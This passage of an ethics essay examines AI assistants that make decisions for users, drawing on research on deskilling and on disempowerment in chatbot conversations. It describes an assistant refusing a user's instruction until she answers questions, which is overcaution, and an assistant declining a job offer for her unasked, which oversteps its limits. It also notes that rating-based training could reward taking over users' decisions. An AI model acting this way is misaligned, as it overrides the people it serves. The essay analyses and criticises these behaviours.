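*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the usual order of priority for medical decisions. Patients who can decide do so. For those who can't, doctors and relatives follow any wishes the patient expressed earlier, through advance care planning or in an *advance directive*, a document with instructions for future medical care. If the patient expressed none, they work out what the patient would probably have wanted, and if they know nothing about the patient's values, they do what seems best for the patient. Predictors help only with working out what a patient would have wanted, so even a very accurate one ranks below a directive.

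One reason for this ranking is that a directive is better evidence, because it records a preference the patient formed. That advantage would shrink as predictors improved and would vanish if they became perfect. The other reason, which would remain even then, is that someone who writes a directive has made a decision and authorised others to carry it out. As Funer and Hempeler report, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock insist that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Similarly, if someone dies without a will, their relatives may know exactly who would have inherited the house, but that knowledge can't take the place of a will.

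Funer and Hempeler therefore want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people decide in advance as into predicting what they would have decided. Several tools already help with advance decisions. The website PREPARE for Your Care helps people explore their values, discuss them with relatives and doctors, and record their wishes. An app called DiAD simulates future states of health so users can consider which they would find acceptable. Other software can flag contradictions in a directive or prompt a doctor to start the conversation.

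A predictor could be one of these tools. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposed algorithm that would tell someone what share of similar people want resuscitation if the chance of surviving to leave hospital is above 30%. While still able to decide, the user could consider the prediction and accept it as their own view, change it or reject it.

Earp and colleagues doubt that this approach is enough. Decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write directives, and those who do often leave instructions that are vague or out of date. Earp's group cites a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed and that predictors can help when a patient has left no guidance. The two groups disagree mainly about where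 to spend money and effort.

Both teams like the idea of software that drafts a directive from its predictions for the user to approve. This could lead many more people to complete one, but, as discussed earlier, defaults influence people's choices. Someone who taps "approve" on a finished document may be accepting the software's guess without having thought about it, and the document would still be treated as their decision. Asking for the user's view before showing the prediction would reduce this risk.

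### When the person can be asked

Defenders of the predictors argue that using one doesn't take a decision away from incapacitated patients, because those patients can't decide. This defence doesn't apply to an assistant that declines for Maya. She can read her email tonight and decide for herself, so the assistant does take a decision away from her.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose the offer expires on Friday while Maya is in surgery, and the assistant is certain that she would accept. If it does nothing, the offer will lapse, which also settles the matter without her. It should first ask the employer for more time. In another of Enoch's cases, which is similar, someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and you can't warn them because you share no language and the interpreter hasn't arrived. Holding them back briefly seems defensible, partly because they can still decide for themselves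 once they know the danger.

If the employer refuses to wait, the assistant has a good case for accepting. It can't give Maya the final say before the deadline, but it can act in line with her commitments, and she can withdraw later if she has to. This reasoning applies only when Maya is unable to answer, as an unconscious patient is, and not when she is busy or hasn't read a message.

### Paternalism in both directions

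If the assistant declines on Monday, correctly predicting that Maya would have declined, she might still call it paternalistic. Seana Shiffrin associates paternalism with a claim to superior judgment, and an assistant that only copies Maya's judgment makes no such claim. But Shiffrin's account also covers people who assume that their own *agency*, meaning their way of getting things done, is superior. If the designers built the assistant to take over because Maya dithers over letters, it could count as paternalistic even though it reached her own answer. If it acts just to save her an evening, as a secretary might, it probably doesn't.

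On other accounts, an act is paternalistic only if it overrides the person's will. If the assistant declines the job for Maya on Monday, it overrides nothing, because she has no view about the job yet, and she would have agreed with the result anyway. But if she has told the assistant to leave employers' emails alone, declining would override her will about who answers, even though it matches what she would decide about the job.

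Acting on a correct prediction is therefore often not paternalistic on either kind of account. But Maya may still object to having been left out, whether or not anyone doubted her competence or acted against her wishes.

An assistant that insists on deliberation can be more paternalistic than one that acts too soon. Suppose Maya reads the offer on the train, sees at once that she doesn't want it, and asks the assistant to send a polite refusal. It replies that she should sleep on such an important decision, and that it won't send anything until she has answered five questions. This is paternalistic on both accounts, because the assistant has replaced her judgment about how much thought the offer needs with its own and has overridden her instruction for her own good. If it is also certain that she would still decline after answering the questions, it is making her do extra work to reach the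 same decision.

A delay isn't always wrong. Scanlon lists four conditions under which laws that restrict people for their own good tend to seem justified:

- People who make a certain choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss.
- The circumstances make their choice a poor guide to what would protect them from it.
- They lose little chance to express themselves.
- The mistake is so common that the law doesn't treat any group as inferior.

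An email program that held every resignation letter written after midnight until breakfast would be much easier to justify than an assistant that held back Maya's refusal because it had classified her as impulsive. Resigning in a temper can be a disaster, tired people choose badly, the writer can still resign in the morning, and the rule applies to everyone. Holding back Maya's refusal singles her out and assumes that declining is a mistake. Scanlon says that people are especially bitter about paternalism when they dispute that their choice was foolish, and Maya could well dispute that declining was.

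### Permission given in advance

Maya can prevent many of these conflicts by deciding beforehand which decisions she wants to make herself. If she tells the assistant to reorder her coffee whenever it runs low, each order carries out a decision of hers. This is a standing authorisation. Muse had the same kind of permission to answer messages about Matt Robb's keyboard. Maya exercises her sovereignty by giving the authorisation, as she would by writing an advance directive, whereas a forecast of her choice involves no act of hers.

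For the same reason, the assistant can't infer permission to make the decision. Scanlon points out that people value "having the choice whether to have the choice" differently. Even if the assistant is certain that Maya would authorise it to answer recruiters, her consent to letting it decide is still only hypothetical. It should ask her, which takes little of her time because one question could cover hundreds of later decisions.

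Maya's answer can justify the outcome only if she gives it under decent conditions. In another of Scanlon's examples, a town has to move hazardous waste. The officials must build fences, put up signs, cover the trucks and warn people to stay indoors before they can say that anyone exposed has no complaint. By that standard, a box Maya ticked while installing the software would be a poor basis for declining jobs in her name.

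She first needs to know which decisions she is delegating. Suppose she authorises the assistant to decline any offer that pays less than she earns now, and 12 of the last 20 recruiters who wrote to her made such offers. The assistant would have declined those 12 and shown her the other eight. If the three jobs that interested her were among the eight, she would have lost nothing she cared about. If she had instead told it to "decline whatever I would decline", it would have decided how to answer all 20, and she would have had no way to foresee what it would do, even though that instruction sounds as clear as the first.

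The assistant also has to tell her what it has done while she can still change it. For coffee, a short message after the order is enough, since the shop will take the bag back. For a refusal, the assistant needs to tell her before sending it. Even then, her silence would be weak evidence that she agreed, because people often leave a default in place.

Finally, Maya has to be able to withdraw the permission easily and with immediate effect. An expiry date would help too. She may forget a rule she made three years ago when she didn't want to move, just as a patient's directive can go out of date. If the permission lapses every year, she has to decide again whether she wants it.

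A standing authorisation can't do everything a choice does. If Scanlon authorised an assistant to pick all his anniversary presents, his wife would receive presents he had approved in advance but not chosen. A broad permission also becomes less convincing the further a case is from what the person had in mind. Someone who says "handle my recruiters" is probably thinking of form letters, not an offer from the one company she has always wanted to join. An assistant should treat such an offer as outside the permission unless she has said otherwise.

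Maya might still want to hand over all of it, including that offer. A designer could reasonably explain what this involves and require her to confirm it. But refusing to let her do it would also overrule her about her own affairs.

### What people say they want

Surveys show what people say they would hand over, though they can't settle who ought to decide. In the largest of three studies that Refolo and colleagues discuss, Wendler's team asked 1,169 patients to imagine being unable to make decisions after a car accident. In this scenario, their doctors could use a predictor of what similar people would want. Of those who answered, 78.9% wanted the doctors to use it in some way and 15.2% didn't.

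| How doctors should use the prediction | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family, who then decide | 54.1% |
| Follow it unless the family objects | 17.7% |
| Follow it even if the family objects | 7.1% |
| Not at all | 15.2% |

Most patients therefore wanted people they knew to decide with the help of the prediction, and few wanted the decision to rest on the prediction alone. Support also depended on the question. When the survey first described the predictor, 45% called it a bad idea. Patients said what they would want for themselves only after later questions had mentioned that the predictor might reduce stress for relatives and make the right treatment more likely. Refolo and colleagues also describe a study in which 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients supported using predictors. Some of the others feared that hospitals would use predictors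 to limit expensive treatment.

People seem less willing to accept decisions based on predictions when they could choose for themselves. Most of the people Sunstein asked about predictive shopping rejected it, even though a wrong purchase matters far less than the wrong medical treatment. The contrast fits the idea that a prediction is more acceptable when the person can't be asked. But the surveys used different questions and groups of people, and Sunstein's respondents may have been thinking of a shop that wanted to sell them more.

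In the recent study *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov gave lay people scenarios about health and finance and compared four adviser designs that differed in how much they prioritized good outcomes or the user's agency. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred a human expert to give information with a recommendation, but an AI to give only the information.

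That preference may not last. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on earlier research, which found that people were much more likely to follow a human's advice than an AI's, but that the difference nearly disappeared when the AI seemed human. A company could therefore make users more willing to take its assistant's advice by giving the assistant a warmer manner, without improving the advice.

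In another passage that the post quotes, Wiesenfeld and Nov note that many people use agents that make decisions for them, despite what participants said they wanted. They ask whether designers should follow what people say or what they do. Neither is quite enough for Maya's assistant. If she uses it every day, that is good evidence that she finds it helpful, but she still hasn't told it which decisions it may make.

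## What happens to a person's ability to decide

Suppose Maya tells her assistant which decisions it may make, and for ten years it answers every recruiter who writes to her. She authorised this and can withdraw her permission at any time. But if she does, she will have to judge job offers herself, and she may have become worse at it.

### How the ability could fade

Deskilling would probably build up gradually. Maya would make fewer decisions, so she would learn less about her own judgment. For example, she would no longer take a job against her instincts and find out a year later whether they were right. With less practice, she would notice fewer of the assistant's mistakes. It would then seem more reliable than it was, and she would have reason to hand over more decisions.

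If a person gets worse at catching an assistant's errors, that can cancel out improvements in the assistant. Suppose the assistant gets 15 decisions in 100 wrong and Maya catches 12 of them, so three get through. If she later catches only six of the 15, nine get through. If she kept catching only 40% of the errors, the assistant's accuracy would have to rise from 85% to 95% to bring the number back to three.

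AI mistakes are also hard to spot. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) note that pilots have warning lights and radiologists can see when a patient has moved during a scan, but a wrong answer from an AI usually comes with no such signal. They describe two kinds of deskilling. People can lose the knowledge they need to judge well, and they can lose confidence in their unaided judgment, which makes them slower to overrule the AI even when they are right. In one study they cite, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and how to work without it.

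Maya has judged job offers before, so if she got worse at it, she might notice, and practice might bring the skill back. Someone who had never learned to judge offers would have no earlier skill to regain or to compare with their current ability.

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of people losing a skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after.

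The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists*. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, so another change between the two periods could have caused some of the fall.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

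| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly after AI. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This group may still have had a modest loss, but probably not one as large as Budzyń and colleagues found (0.69), although the two studies counted different growths.

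Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the disagreement. The doctors in Budzyń's study were still using AI in some of their colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. AI may therefore have made doctors less attentive for a while without destroying their skill. But the inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

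If the effect is temporary, Maya could hand over decisions and recover her judgment later. But she would have far fewer chances to practise than the experienced doctors, who each performed about 180 colonoscopies in a phase.

### Never acquiring a skill

Two randomised trials tested whether AI stops people from learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the larger one in 2025. Knowledge at Wharton describes how nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a tutoring chatbot, or with only their usual materials. The tutor, which the researchers built with input from teachers, gave hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI. Machine Herald (2026) reports these results, compared with students who had no AI:

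| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with the plain chatbot asked for the answer and copied it, even though the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from studying wrong answers. A more accurate chatbot would remove that problem, but it might give students less reason to think for themselves.

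The tutor prevented the harm but did not improve exam results, despite the large gain in practice scores. A teacher who looked only at those scores would have thought both chatbots were helping students learn. Maya could make the same mistake if she judged her ability to decide by how well her decisions turned out with the assistant's help.

In the other trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had to complete two tasks using a code library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which the researchers describe as a 17% difference, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

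Programmers with AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. Those without AI had typically run into three errors during the tasks and worked out how to fix them, while those with AI had typically run into one.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| What the programmers did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
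|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The groups are tiny. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who scored well may have been more interested in learning. Still, as in the school trial, people learned little when they did nothing further with the answers the AI gave them. The two highest scorers also let the AI write the code first, which suggests that people may not have to do all the work themselves if they question what the AI has done.

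Programmers who asked the chat assistant only about concepts put in more effort than those who delegated everything, but finished just two and a half minutes later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that need less human involvement to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did.

### Accepting wrong answers

People also have to notice when an AI is wrong, and they often don't. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems that tend to suggest a wrong answer at first glance. They could consult an AI that the researchers had set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the AI when its answer was right,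 and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

*Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to. Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even doctors who had taken a course on using AI.

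Shaw and Nave point out that surrender can be rational, and their figures support this. If the AI is right half the time, following it as these people did raises average accuracy by 5 points (0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 15). If it is right 85% of the time and people respond the same way, the gain is 19 points. But both gains assume the AI is available, and the experiments did not test whether people became worse at reasoning without it.

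People checked the AI more when they were paid for correct answers and got feedback on their mistakes. Maya would get no such feedback if her assistant declined jobs for her, because she would never find out what the jobs were like.

### From tasks to one's own life

All of these studies measure skill at tasks with correct answers, and Maya's decision about where to work may not have one. The results therefore don't directly show what would happen to her ability to make that decision.

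The effect could be smaller for her, because judging a job draws on self-knowledge that she also uses with friends, at work and when she plans a holiday. She would keep practising parts of the skill even if she never answered a recruiter. But the effect could also be larger, because the results of major decisions take years to appear and the decisions themselves are rare, whereas a programmer who skips one exercise can do another the next day.

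Nobody can say yet whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population, though better data could help settle this. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that records of AI use show which tasks people do with it, but not whether they get better at those tasks on their own. Controlled experiments do measure unaided ability, but only in narrow groups and settings.

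Buijsman and colleagues divide the ability to govern one's own decisions into two parts. *Skilled competence* is the ability to make informed judgments in an area. *Authentic value-formation* is the ability to form values and preferences that are genuinely one's own. For Maya, competence includes comparing what each salary leaves after rent and noticing what a contract leaves out, while value-formation includes discovering how much she would give up to live near her friends.

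The trials above are about competence, which people can often rebuild through practice. Buijsman and colleagues think a change in values is harder to repair, because people may not notice it and may then judge it by their new values. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from an AI that favoured one side. The writers tended to adopt the AI's position, both in their text and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't.

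An opinion about social media matters much less to most people than a career, and the researchers measured it soon after the writing task. The experiment makes it plausible that an AI can influence what people value without their noticing, but it doesn't show that the influence lasts or affects their deepest commitments.

An assistant that decides for Maya could also affect her values without introducing any bias. If it always declines jobs far from her friends, she never has to ask how much living near them is worth to her. Her preference might stay as it was at 30 because nothing tested it. She might also be less prepared for a choice the assistant couldn't make, such as whether to move abroad with a partner.

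### What people hand over to a chatbot

Evidence about personal decisions comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user:

| Type | What happens | Example |
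|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI encourages a false belief | It confirms that relatives are conspiring against the user |
| Value judgment distortion | The user lets the AI make moral judgments | It declares a partner "toxic" and says the user must leave |
| Action distortion | The user lets the AI make or carry out decisions that depend on values | It writes a break-up message that the user sends unchanged |

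Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common type, appeared in only about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for each of the other two types appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The risk was much higher in conversations on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

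These figures measure potential, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next. The researchers found signs that action distortion had actually happened in 0.018% of conversations. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate may be higher, since people who regret a message may not tell the chatbot.

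To find out how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. It was above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't realize it was false.

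A company that trained its assistant on immediate ratings could therefore reward it for taking over people's decisions. But the high ratings may partly reflect real help, or a considered wish to let someone else decide. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models used to score responses during training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

The classifications are approximate. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a rating of "severe" could count as close even if the human chose "moderate".

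The study also can't show whether anyone became worse at deciding. It looked at single conversations and defined disempowerment by what happened to the user rather than what the user could still do. Someone could send one message they didn't mean and still be capable of writing their own. The users had also asked for Claude's help, whereas an assistant that turned down a job on Maya's behalf without being asked would give her no chance to reject its draft.

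### Which skills are worth keeping

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values. Buijsman and colleagues similarly think a programmer may reasonably lose some ability to write code alone if they produce better code with AI.

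By that standard, Maya can safely forget how to reorder coffee. She has more reason to keep her ability to judge jobs, because she needs it to check the assistant's work, decide whether to withdraw its permission, and handle offers unlike any in its records.

A stronger defence of handing over decisions is that it frees attention for more important ones. A person who no longer has to choose coffee, compare phone contracts and schedule dentist appointments has more time to think about where to live. Buijsman and colleagues accept that relying on technology for one task often gives people more control over their larger goals. On this view, an assistant could make Maya better at major decisions by taking over the minor ones.

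That is plausible, but none of these trials tested it. The programmers who used AI didn't save a significant amount of time, and even when an assistant does save time, people may spend it on something other than thinking. The argument also works best for decisions that teach people little. Choices such as which recruiters to answer, whether to ask for a raise and which project to join fall between the coffee and the job offer. They come up often enough for Maya to learn from the results, and they resemble the larger decisions she will face later. If the assistant made all of these choices to save her attention for the larger decisions, she could face those with very little practice.

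### Support that keeps people in practice

Helping someone think can also weaken their skills, and most of the evidence above is about this kind of help. The students and programmers had to ask the AI before it did anything, and the colonoscopy software only marked areas for a doctor to examine, so none of these systems made a decision before the person could. An assistant that sent Maya a finished analysis of every offer could therefore weaken her skills even if she made every final decision.

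Buijsman and colleagues suggest giving people their own part of the work instead of asking them to correct an AI, because people struggle to stay attentive when errors are rare. In a breast-screening study they cite, one radiologist and an AI examined the same scans independently, and patients went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected more cancers and took less of doctors' time than the usual reading by two radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising the whole task.

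Similarly, Maya and her assistant could each pick the three most promising messages from recruiters, with Maya choosing before she sees the assistant's list, and then compare. She might notice something she had overlooked in a message that only the assistant picked, or realize from one that only she picked that the assistant's picture of her was out of date. This would take longer than approving the assistant's list, so it makes more sense once a month than every day.

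The assistant could also give hints before answers, as the tutoring chatbot did. If Maya asked whether a salary was good, it could first ask her to estimate what she would have left after rent. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, reports that AI can help students manage their own learning when it is designed to focus on strategy and reflection and never to supply answers. But Maya should be able to turn the hints off when she has only ten minutes to reply to an employer.

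If the assistant let her make some choices herself so that it could check its forecasts, she would also get some practice at deciding. These choices would be small, though, and nobody knows how much choosing her own coffee would help her choose a job.

Fan proposes a way to compare such designs. With users' consent, researchers would randomly vary whether an AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the person's own work, and later test what each person can do without the AI. They would also have to work out what to test for decisions like Maya's, which they couldn't mark right or wrong. They could give her an unfamiliar offer and see whether she asks about the things that would change her mind, notices a misleading claim and can say what would make her reconsider.
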